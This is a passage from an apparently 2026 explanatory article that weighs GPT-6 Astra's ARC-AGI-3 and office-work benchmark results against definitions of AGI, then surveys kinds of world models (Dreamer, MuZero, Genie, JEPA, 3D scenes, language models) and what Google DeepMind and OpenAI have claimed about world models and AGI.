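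To set the baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. Around ten people tried each game, once each and without practice. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Until April 2026, it was the second-best player's number of actions, which depended too much on luck, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

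The median leaves out people who got stuck, so a score of 100% means playing about as efficiently as a typical successful player on every level. Most of the human testers didn't manage that. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. In the 25 public games, people finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the benchmark's scale.

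### Two scores for one model

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%. In September, on a set of 55 unpublished games, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The 62.7% comes from the standard harness, a minimal set-up used for every company's models. The model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it has to choose what to write down and loses its hidden reasoning. The 99.9% comes from a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's own memory management, which keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when the conversation gets too long.

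OpenAI had argued for these settings in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. OpenAI found that Sol was working out the game from scratch at every move and, in long games, losing its record of the earliest moves. Keeping its reasoning between moves and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are general-purpose and available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark.

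The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Using the adapter, Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many launch reports did, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the rise was from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still very large for two months.

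The standard score is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human testers could keep their train of thought between key presses. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. With the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

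Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The same list reports GPT-6's adapter score, so the later figures are probably not standard-harness scores either. Some developers remain far behind. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6% in October.

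ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the games cover a narrow range of skills. They are also deterministic (the same move in the same state always has the same result) and every level has a fixed goal, which makes them much more predictable than work such as an overnight shift in a supermarket.

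Forrester, a research firm, argues that AGI has arrived but is barely competent, and that independent experts keep changing the criteria as systems meet them. The second criticism has some force against ARC Prize, which had called its human data "the receipt" for the claim that AGI did not yet exist. But failing a test can be good evidence that a system isn't AGI even if passing is weak evidence that it is, just as an accountant must be able to add but needs other skills too. ARC Prize also said at the benchmark's launch, when every model was failing, that a saturated score would not prove AGI.

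### Weaker results at office work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, but much lower on some tests of professional work. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as close to real office processes, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks.

吴 concludes that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers are checkable, but often fails when a process is long and its goal is vague. Astra's ability to cope with ARC-AGI-3, where the rules are hidden, complicates this conclusion. Length alone might explain much of the difference. A 4% error rate would be excellent on an exam, but an agent that makes errors at that rate on each step of a 20-step workflow, and can't correct them, will complete only about 44% of workflows, which is far too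 few for running payroll unattended.

These scores are weaker evidence against AGI than they look, because OpenAI gives no human results for either test. Experienced office workers might fail many of the tasks too. Progress on AutomationBench has also been quick, with Astra more than doubling the 18.1% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Agents' Last Exam, the score rose only from 53.6% to 59.3%.

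### Astra against the definitions

AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and concluded that none is generally accepted. It had no direct evidence for several of them. For the oldest, Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Other tests need a body, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.

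The society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The result is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but weaker evidence about whether Astra is AGI.

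Hassabis still thought AGI lay in the future. In October, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide) reported that he expected it in 2028 or 2029. In an earlier interview, he had named continual learning, memory and consistency among the capabilities AI still lacked. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning only within a single game, and a model's notes are not kept after the game ends, so even a perfect score would not show whether an agent would get better at a job from one month to the next.

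The table applies the main definitions of AGI to Astra. The verdicts are inferences from its published results.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas's open-ended usefulness | Meets | The first large language models already did |
| *Levels of AGI*, "emerging" | Meets | The 2023 version of ChatGPT already had this rating |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Untested | Nobody has compared it with skilled adults across a wide enough range of tasks |
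| OpenAI's charter | Fails on current evidence | It has not outperformed people at most paid work, and it scores under half on AutomationBench |
| Microsoft–OpenAI profit threshold | Untested | The companies dropped the clause before Astra's release |
| Burnell and colleagues | Untested | Needs private tests and a human sample for all ten faculties |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Untested | Long-term memory storage is the likeliest weakness |
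| Chollet and ARC Prize | Meets in part | It learns these games efficiently, but they cover few human skills |
| Legg and Hutter | Untestable | There is no threshold, and nobody can compute the score |
| Hassabis's full range of cognition | Fails, in his own judgement | He still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 |
| Hassabis's Einstein Test | Untested | Astra's training included physics from after 1911 |

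On this evidence, Brockman and Huang are right only under the loosest definitions of AGI, which much older models also met. Whether most of the other definitions have been met is unsettled because nobody has run the tests.

Marcus prefers a test that he devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage for a bet about the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Seven are things that a capable professional or hobbyist might do:

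- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write accurate short biographies
- write legal briefs without invented cases
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel.

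Astra's results are most relevant to the video game and proof tasks, but ARC-AGI-3's games are much simpler than commercial ones, and formalising one proof doesn't show that a model can formalise any proof. Astra is therefore still far from having demonstrated eight of the tasks. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The list supports this objection, because only seven of its tasks are ordinary. To reach eight, a system would have to produce at least one piece of prize-worthy work, which almost no human could do. The bar is too high for human-level AI, but it does have the advantage that Marcus and Brundage wrote it down in advance.

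### World models inside the games

A player who can predict the effect of a move doesn't have to use an action to find out. ARC-AGI-3's scoring therefore rewards a good world model, which makes the benchmark relevant to whether AGI needs one.

StochasticGoose, the program that won a preview competition in 2025, had only a crude model of the games. It trained a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, which is much less useful than predicting what the change would be. It then searched widely for a winning combination of actions, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

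Astra built fuller models. In one game about mechanisms of adjustable length, Astra recorded the level, the length of each part, the clicks that controlled it and the planned order of changes, using an algebraic shorthand it made up as it went along. ARC Prize also tested it in a harness where it could write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra started with a pathfinding program, added the rules of combat and the patrols' movements, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened on screen. This amounts to writing out P(s′ | s, a) for the game. Because the game is deterministic, the probability is 1 for one next state and 0 for all others.

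Other developers have built the same idea into their harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, an agent that can have a separate builder write an executable world model of the game. Tycho tries to falsify this model before planning with it. Its developers reported 100% on the public games. Those games are easier than the hidden ones and anyone can prepare for them, so the score is much weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's.

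Astra had no learned simulator in either harness. It worked out the rules from a few dozen moves and kept them as text or code. This is good evidence that a capable agent models its environment, and it counts against the idea that someone always has to build the model separately. But the complete rules of one of these games fit into a few lines of notes. Rules for a shelf of tins would have to cover friction, weight and how a dented tin rolls, which are much harder to infer from a few moves or to write down briefly.

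## What a world model is, and the kinds that share the name

Astra's notes on its puzzle games are a recent example of an idea older than AI research. In 1943, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out several actions and choose the best one. As Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts, Craik thought that calculating machines could also model external events.

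AI researchers first built such models by hand. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU used a simulated table of blocks to answer questions like "Can a pyramid support a block?" But hand-built models didn't work in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Brooks said, "The world is its own best model." On that view, a robot should look at the world again instead of consulting an internal copy.

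Machine learning researchers revived the idea. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces an early version to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described a controller with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber did this with modern neural networks and showed that agents could train entirely inside the resulting simulations.

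In the Stanford lecture *World of World Modeling*, Gu (2026) quoted the computer scientist Jitendra Malik's complaint that control theorists had been using the term "dynamics model" since 1960 and that the new term, "world model", has caused a lot of confusion. Gu, who works at Google DeepMind, defines a world model as the "model" in model-based reinforcement learning.

### The definition

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent uses predictions about its environment to choose or improve its actions. Besides predicting the next state s′ from the present state s and the action a, the model often predicts the reward r:

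P(s′, r | s, a)

The Genie models leave out r.

Suppose a glass stands near the edge of a table, above a tiled floor, and a robot can push it or leave it alone. The robot's world model predicts a 90% chance that a push would break the glass, for a reward of −5, and a 10% chance that the glass would end up on the floor unbroken, for a reward of −1. The expected reward of pushing is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−1) = −4.6. Leaving the glass alone has an expected reward of 0, so the robot can reject the push without trying it.

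An agent rarely observes the whole state, so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives a version, P(o′ | history, a), that predicts the next observation o′, such as the next camera image. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far.

LeCun (2026) adds a condition in the lecture *World Models*, defining a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention. This condition matters when recordings are misleading. Suppose the people in the training videos are careful with glass and push only plastic cups off tables. A model that learned this correlation would predict that whatever falls will bounce. That prediction would hold for the people in the videos but fail when a robot pushes a wine glass off a table.

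### Policies, video generators and game engines

A policy may have learned to grip glasses gently without producing any prediction of what a push would do. Zhu shows how a policy and a world model fit together:

P(a, o′ | history) = π(a | history) × P(o′ | history, a)

The policy gives the chance that the robot pushes the glass, and the world model gives the chance that a pushed glass breaks. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the robot pushes the glass and it breaks.

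A passive video generator continues a clip without taking an action as input, so it estimates only P(o′ | history). In effect, it averages over the actions of people in its training videos. Suppose that when these people reach for a glass, they pick it up safely 98% of the time and knock it off the table the other 2%. Given a frame of a hand near a glass, the generator should show a fall in about 2% of its continuations. A world model also receives the action, so it can predict that the glass will almost always fall if pushed and almost never if gripped carefully.

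A game engine has the right inputs and outputs for a world model, but it is a hand-written simulator. Zhu reserves the term for learned models, while World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) notes that people also apply it to physics engines.

### Latent world models

Predicting every pixel of the next camera image is expensive, and most of the pixels don't matter to the robot. A latent world model first compresses the observations into a *latent state*, a list of numbers whose meaning the network works out during training, and makes its predictions there. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. Their predictive model works like this:

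1. An encoder combines the previous latent state, the last action and the new image into the current latent state.
2. A dynamics network takes that latent state and a possible action, and predicts the next latent state.
3. Other networks turn a latent state back into an image and estimate the reward. During training, errors in the redrawn image force the encoder to keep the information needed to draw the scene.
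4. To look ahead, the program repeats step 2, feeding each predicted latent state back in with another action. It doesn't have to draw anything.

Because step 1 includes the previous latent state, the model can keep track of things that are out of view. If someone puts a cereal box in front of the glass, the latent state can still record that the glass is there. Predicting latent states also takes less computation than predicting images. Even a 64 by 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, while a latent state might have a few hundred, so the agent can consider many more pushes and grips in the same time.

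Dreamer agents train their policies on these imagined sequences. Hafner thinks this separates Dreamer 4, which learned its model from recordings of people playing Minecraft, from Genie 3. 蒋 (2026) reports in a Chinese article, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, that Hafner considers Dreamer 4 more than a world model because it is an agent with a world model inside it.

### Models that predict only what planning needs

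Dreamer's latent state has to hold enough information to redraw the scene. MuZero, a DeepMind program, drops that requirement. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict the reward, the policy (which actions look worth taking) and the value, which is the total future reward to expect. It has three functions:

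s⁰ = h(observations so far)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's function h turns the observations into a starting hidden state, s⁰. The function g takes the previous hidden state and an imagined action aᵏ, and returns a predicted reward rᵏ and a new hidden state sᵏ. The function f estimates the policy pᵏ and the value vᵏ from sᵏ. MuZero uses these functions to search through possible sequences of actions, running 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

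During training, the program runs the model through five consecutive actions from a recorded game. At each step, it compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with how the game later went, and the predicted policy with the moves the search preferred, but it doesn't check whether the hidden state resembles the board.

A robot with this kind of model might use the same hidden state for a glass in five pieces and a glass in fifty, if it loses 5 points for either. It could choose its actions well without being able to describe the floor. The 2019 version of g is also deterministic, so it returns a single next state instead of a probability for each possible one. It could learn that a push loses 4.6 points on average, but it would not produce separate states for the broken and the unbroken glass.

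This was enough to play games well. MuZero had to learn the rules of chess and shogi, yet it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in. It slightly surpassed AlphaZero at Go and beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, the learned model still worked well in 10-second searches, although it was trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari games, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest may be because the learned model was less accurate there.

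### Interactive video models

The Genie models output video. Online videos rarely come with a record of which buttons the player pressed, so Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, had the model infer the actions. They trained it on 30,000 hours of footage from 2D platform games, and it has three parts:

- The *latent action model* receives the past frames and the next frame, and has to summarise the change between them as one of only eight codes. A decoder then tries to redraw the next frame from the past frames and the code. Because there are so few codes, each one has to capture an important change, such as the character jumping.
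- The *tokenizer* compresses the frames into symbols from a vocabulary of 1,024.
- The *dynamics model* takes the symbols for the past frames and an action code, and predicts the symbols for the next frame.

A user plays by supplying a picture and picking a number from 0 to 7. The model generates a frame and adds it to the history, and the user picks again. Users have to find out what each number does, but its effect stays the same from scene to scene.

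Bruce and colleagues also tested whether the codes affected the generated video. They generated clips once with the inferred codes and once with random codes, and measured how much further the random version was from the real footage. If both had been equally close, it would have meant the codes had no effect. Another Genie model, trained on robot videos without the motor commands, learned how a bag of crisps changes shape when a robot handles it.

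A robot can't carry out an action code until someone connects it to real commands, as Zhu points out. The codes also summarise changes regardless of who caused them. If cats pushed the glass in most of the training videos, one code might come to mean "the glass falls" without any hand movement.

Google DeepMind's announcements of the later versions give less technical detail. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, explain that the model still generates one frame at a time, now at 24 frames per second, and that each frame must take account of a growing history. Its visual memory reaches back about a minute, or roughly 1,440 frames. Some earlier models had almost no memory. Willison (2024) described one that replaced the whole world whenever the player looked straight up at the sky. Google DeepMind says that other Gemini models help keep the simulation coherent in Genie 4.

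Genie 3 also lets an agent perform only a narrow range of actions, though users can type in events such as a change in the weather. A user could type that the glass falls off the table, but that doesn't let an agent choose where and how hard to push the glass and then see whether it falls.

### Joint-embedding models

LeCun thinks that predicting pixels is a mistake. Nobody can predict where every shard of a broken glass will land, and a network trained to minimise its average squared error will produce a blur. If a shard is equally likely to land on the left or the right, the best single prediction is a half-transparent shard in both places.

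His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It encodes both the present observation and the next one, and tries to predict the second encoding from the first:

error = ‖g(φ(o), a) − φ(o′)‖²

Here φ is the encoder, g is the predictor and a is the action. Because the target is also an encoding, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each shard, and keep the fact that the glass is broken.

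This freedom allows the encoder to output the same list of numbers, c, for every image. The predictor would then always have zero error if it output c, even though the model would contain no information about the glass or anything else. Researchers call this *collapse*.

LeCun lists two main ways to prevent the encoder from giving every input the same encoding. The first is distillation, in which a second copy of the encoder that changes more slowly supplies the targets. This works in practice, even though a constant encoder would still have zero error. The other way is to reward encodings that carry more information. For example, the SIGReg method takes the encodings of many images, measures them along many directions and pushes the values along each direction towards a bell curve of fixed width. A constant encoder produces a single spike, so it gets a large penalty.

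Meta's V-JEPA 2, which uses distillation and learned from about a million hours of video, is the most complete public demonstration of JEPA. At first, it only predicts the encodings of hidden parts of a video, without actions as input. Meta then made a version that takes a robot's actions as input, and only this version fits the definition of a world model above. To plan, the robot encodes a picture of its goal, such as the glass standing in the middle of the table, and searches for actions that bring the predicted encoding close to the goal's. It can then take the first action, look again and make a new plan.

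Preventing collapse doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps the right information. It could encode the wallpaper in detail and leave out the glass. Randall Balestriero, who has built JEPA models with LeCun, said in an interview reported by 蒋 that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstract information is useful. Hafner doubts that a model should compress the world so much.

LeCun's argument about blur is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to networks that output one average picture. Genie samples one possible outcome, so it can draw a particular set of shards. His other argument, that drawing the shards wastes effort, seems right for a robot that only has to keep the glass from breaking, but less convincing for one that also has to sweep up the shards if it breaks.

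### Explicit 3D scenes

World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes models that output the geometry of a scene. Its Marble system turns text, images or video into a 3D scene in two forms. The first is made of *Gaussian splats*, many soft, coloured blobs positioned in space that a computer can draw quickly from any angle. The second is a *collision mesh*, a surface that a physics engine uses to detect when objects touch.

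World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a newer model that ties each input image to the camera's position. The model generates new views and depth maps, which record how far away each point is, and combines them into a cloud of 3D points. It then fills the gaps and converts the cloud into splats. World Labs reconstructed two large spaces this way from phone videos, using 24 frames for each. A table in such a scene can't turn into a different table while the camera points elsewhere, because the stored geometry doesn't change.

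To simulate the glass falling, a physics engine has to calculate its motion using the scene's geometry and further information such as mass and friction. Atlas can help build simulations that include moving objects, but the 3D scene alone isn't enough.

Mistakes in the geometry also cause mistakes in the physics. World Labs warns that generated objects can look correct but be the wrong size. A glass that falls from a table 0.75 metres high takes 0.39 seconds to reach the floor and hits it at 3.8 metres per second. If the model makes everything twice as large, the fall takes 0.55 seconds and the glass lands at 5.4 metres per second, even though a picture of the scene could look the same.

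### Language models and implicit world models

A language world model describes states, actions and results in words. For the glass, it might output "The glass falls, breaks on the tiles and spills water under the table."

Zhu explains how ordinary next-word prediction can produce such a model. Suppose the training text alternates between observations and actions: the glass is near the edge, the hand pushes it, the glass is on the floor. Learning to predict the action that follows an observation amounts to learning a policy, while learning to predict the result that follows an action amounts to learning a world model. Developers of web agents already train models to predict the consequences of actions such as clicking a link, which lets an agent compare its options before acting. Web pages suit this method better than physical events like the falling glass, because they are already mostly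 text.

An *implicit* world model is predictive knowledge inside a model that nobody built as a simulator. A robot's policy might slow the hand whenever a glass is near the edge of a table, which would suggest that the network represents the risk of a fall. The policy outputs only hand movements, so researchers have to look for the prediction inside the network, for instance by training a small classifier to read the glass's position from the network's internal activity.

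Gu applies the term even more broadly, counting some value functions as implicit world models. A function that estimates how close an agent can get to a chosen goal within ten steps does predict the future, but only in that one respect.

Whether language models contain implicit world models is disputed. Angjoo Kanazawa of the University of California, Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* that a large language model "already has a very good world model", but that researchers don't understand how it works. Quanta Magazine instead describes what language models contain as "bags of heuristics", or disconnected rules of thumb.

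### The glass, seven ways

| Kind | Output after the push | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent (Dreamer) | A new latent state and a reward, with an image if needed | Is it better to push the glass or leave it alone? | How fast is the glass falling, in metres per second? |
| Planning only (MuZero) | A reward, a value and promising next actions | What should the robot do next? | What does the floor look like? |
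| Interactive video (Genie) | Frames of the glass falling | What would a camera record? | How bad is the result? |
| Joint-embedding (JEPA with actions) | An encoding of the predicted scene | Which action brings the scene closest to a goal picture? | Where is each shard? |
| Explicit 3D (Marble) | No change, only the shapes and positions from before the push | How far is the glass from the edge? | Where does the glass land? |
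| Language | A description in words | Would the glass break on a carpet? | Exactly how far does the water spread? |
| Implicit | Only the model's usual output, such as a hand movement | None directly | Any, until researchers extract the prediction |

The table shows what each model's output contains, but a model may still get the kind of question it is built to answer wrong. Engineers can fill some of the gaps by combining models. For example, a language model could take Genie's video as input and rate how bad the result is.

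### Three hard cases

OpenAI's Sora and similar video generators don't take actions as input. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats them as a way to learn physical regularities from video, but not always as world models in the strict sense. A text prompt can work like an action, as when someone asks for a video of a hand pushing a glass off a table, but it fixes the whole clip in advance. The user can't see the glass wobble and then decide to catch it. Such a generator is at best a world model with one very long step, which is of little use to an agent that has to react.

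*A language model that answers physics questions.* 蒋 opens with almost the same example used here. A chatbot asked what happens when a glass is knocked off a table explains potential energy and stress waves at length, while a child of five or six just says that the glass breaks. Neither answer proves much, because a model can repeat a textbook explanation without being able to apply it.

A better test would be to describe a state and an action to the model, ask for the next state, then feed its answer back in with a new action, and repeat this for many steps. The predictions should change with the action but not with the wording. A language model that passes is working as a world model for the environment tested, whatever its developers built it for. Zhu cautions that ordinary language training doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long sequences.

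A perfect film of the falling glass is more accurate than any world model, but it shows the result of only one action. It can't show what would happen if the robot pushed more gently. Genie can regenerate a real clip from its first frame and the actions it inferred from the rest, and it can generate something new when given different actions.

A large enough library of films would satisfy the formula, since a program could look up the film that matched each series of actions. Even if the robot made just one yes-or-no choice every tenth of a second, ten seconds of behaviour would need 2¹⁰⁰ films, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The Shanghai team excludes this case by defining a world model as a compressed model made with limited computing resources. That seems sensible, because the library couldn't predict what would happen to a glass that nobody had filmed.

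### Arguments over the name

Mitchell (2023), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, an essay in Science, that AI systems seemed to lack the rich internal models that people use to predict the results of actions, plan in unfamiliar situations and imagine what would have happened otherwise. By 2026, 蒋 reports, she was complaining that "world model" had come to stand for whatever current AI lacks, and she worried that the industry would use it as a catch-all for everything that separates today's AI from AGI. She expects world models to bring real improvements, but she thinks intelligence has many other parts, including metacognition, here meaning knowing how uncertain one's own predictions are.

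People who say that AGI needs a world model may mean that it has to predict the consequences of its actions, which few would deny, or that it has to practise in generated video, which is much more debatable. Asking what the model's inputs and outputs are usually makes clear which they mean.

In June 2026, World Labs tried to reduce the confusion by dividing world models into three types by what they output. *Renderers* output images for people to look at, *simulators* output the state of the world, and *planners* output actions. World Labs counts Genie 3 as a renderer. In July, the Shanghai team applied the same division to the loop between an agent and its environment. The simulator predicts the next state, the renderer predicts what the agent will observe in that state, and the planner compares the possible futures and picks an action.

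The division is useful, but it broadens the term. A planner in this sense does the job of a policy, so it counts as a world model under the definition at the start of this section only if it also predicts what its actions will do. The Shanghai team objects that one internal model could produce images, states and actions, so sorting by output doesn't show how the model works. The team therefore also classifies models by whether they represent the world as pixels, latent states or 3D structures. In this scheme, Dreamer combines a latent simulator with a policy, while Marble uses 3D structures and is part renderer, part simulator.

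People also tend to define world models in ways that favour their own products. World Labs makes 3D scenes and calls simulators the most consequential of the three types. LeCun, whose company AMI Labs develops JEPA models, says world models should not be simulators or video generators, which would exclude Genie 4. Google DeepMind describes Genie 4 as "world simulation", although World Labs says renderers can't be trusted to train a robot.

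Keeping the evidence for each kind of world model separate matters more than the choice of name. MuZero's success at Go is good evidence that predicting rewards and values helps an agent plan. It provides very little evidence about whether an agent can learn useful skills in Genie's generated video, because MuZero did not have to generate images.

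## What the labs claim world models do for AGI

Google DeepMind has linked world models to AGI at each main Genie release since December 2024. OpenAI made similar claims for its video generator, Sora, before it shut Sora down in 2026. Some of these claims present world models only as a useful place to train robots, while others imply that nobody will build AGI without them.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind released Genie 2 on 4 December 2024. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers had too few rich and varied environments for training general *embodied* agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. They called the model "the path to solving a structural problem", which was how to train such agents safely while giving them the breadth that progress towards AGI requires. Calling it "the path" was a strong claim, because most of the example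 worlds lasted only 10 to 20 seconds.

The "stepping stone" phrase first appeared with Genie 3 on 5 August 2025, when Parker-Holder and Fruchter also wrote that they expected the technology to play "a critical role as we push toward AGI". According to Human Progress, Fruchter told reporters that the main benefit would come from training agents for general-purpose tasks, which he called essential to reaching AGI. Such training could be essential even if it happened somewhere other than Genie. The lab later repeated the stepping-stone claim to other researchers in the abstract for NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*.

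On 29 January 2026, Google opened Genie 3 to its AI Ultra subscribers in the US through a web app. In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) contrasted it with the lab's older agents for chess and Go, which each had to master only one environment. They wrote that "building AGI requires systems that navigate the diversity of the real world", and they presented Genie 3 as the lab's way of meeting that requirement.

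Google DeepMind went further when it announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, stating that "understanding and simulating the world is a crucial aspect of building AGI" (quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4*, 2026). This could mean that developers have to simulate the world to train an AGI, or that the AGI itself has to simulate it. The rest of the announcement supports both readings. It mentions training environments for robots and agents, but The Indian Express also quotes a passage about "hybrid world models", which would combine the step-by-step reasoning of code and language models with simulation in pixels. Google DeepMind described bringing Genie and its Gemini language models closer together as an early step in this direction. In a hybrid, Genie would be part of the agent as well as its training environment.

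Hassabis's own statements are less specific. Observer reported that when Genie 3 came out, he wrote that world models were "very close to my heart" and that he could only dream of such technology when he was designing simulation games in the 1990s. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* reports that he thinks scaling up language models won't be enough for AGI and that further breakthroughs are needed. World models are an obvious candidate for one of them, since he also says that an AGI will have to understand the physical world. The same article reports that Adam Brown, a Google DeepMind researcher, is less doubtful about language models and compares next-word prediction to evolution, a simple rule that produces great complexity at a large enough scale.

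The most careful version of the lab's case is in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview with Jack Parker-Holder and Diego Rivas at Google's I/O conference in 2026. They presented world models as indispensable for AI with a body, because robots need realistic simulations to train in. But they also compared the field to language models in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. Robotics teams are still working on reliable gripping and walking, and Parker-Holder expects world models to help most with the next problem, coping with people who behave unpredictably.

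### The story of Sora

OpenAI announced Sora, a model that turned text into videos of up to a minute, on 15 February 2024. The announcement, OpenAI's *Sora*, called the ability to understand and simulate the real world "an important milestone for achieving AGI". OpenAI's technical report from the same day, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), did not mention AGI. It argued that scaling up video models was a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. As evidence, it reported that Sora had learned, without built-in rules about objects or 3D space, to keep track of people and objects that went out of view. It also acknowledged that Sora could not model glass shattering accurately.

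The Sora team's claims were stronger than the report's. According to The Decoder, the developers thought that larger models would learn causality and complex physics, and that the team already had enough data and methods to achieve AGI. LeCun, then at Meta, did not expect Sora to succeed.

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that models with better world simulation would be "critical for training AI models that deeply understand the physical world". Its best example was a missed basketball shot. Earlier video models sometimes teleported the ball into the hoop to satisfy the prompt, but in Sora 2 it bounces off the backboard. This matters for training because an agent can't learn to aim if the simulator shows its missed shots going in.

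OpenAI launched Sora 2 as a social app in which people could put themselves into short videos. Altman defended this the following month in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He agreed that Sora didn't look relevant to AGI, but bet that really great world models would be "much more important to AGI than people think", though he added that Sora would get only a small share of OpenAI's computing power.

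Less than six months after launching the Sora app, OpenAI announced that it was closing it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January and that Sora was using a lot of computing power OpenAI wanted for other work. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) adds that the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing, and that Fidji Simo had told staff to stop being distracted by "side quests". OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, blamed a lack of computing power but said of creative tools that "it's not a 'never'", according to The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*.

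The research continued, and a spokesperson told Axios that the Sora team would work on world simulation for robotics. Brockman told Big Technology that Sora belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, and that OpenAI couldn't pursue both branches for the products it had in mind. He said the choice was about timing, not how important each branch was. Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on text models, he replied "absolutely, yes".

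The closure is weak evidence against the AGI claim, because an unpopular video app could fail whether or not world models lead to AGI. But it shows how OpenAI ranked its options when computing power was short. Brockman was confident that text models would reach AGI, so he can't have thought the Sora branch was necessary.

In October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI might revive Sora through a start-up that makes AI video for filmmakers. The start-up's founders are the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora research lead Bill Peebles and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), the start-up would get enough access to customise Sora substantially, though perhaps not access to the model's weights. 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive shares in return.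 If the deal goes ahead, Sora will return as a film tool, which has little to do with AGI.

### Other developers

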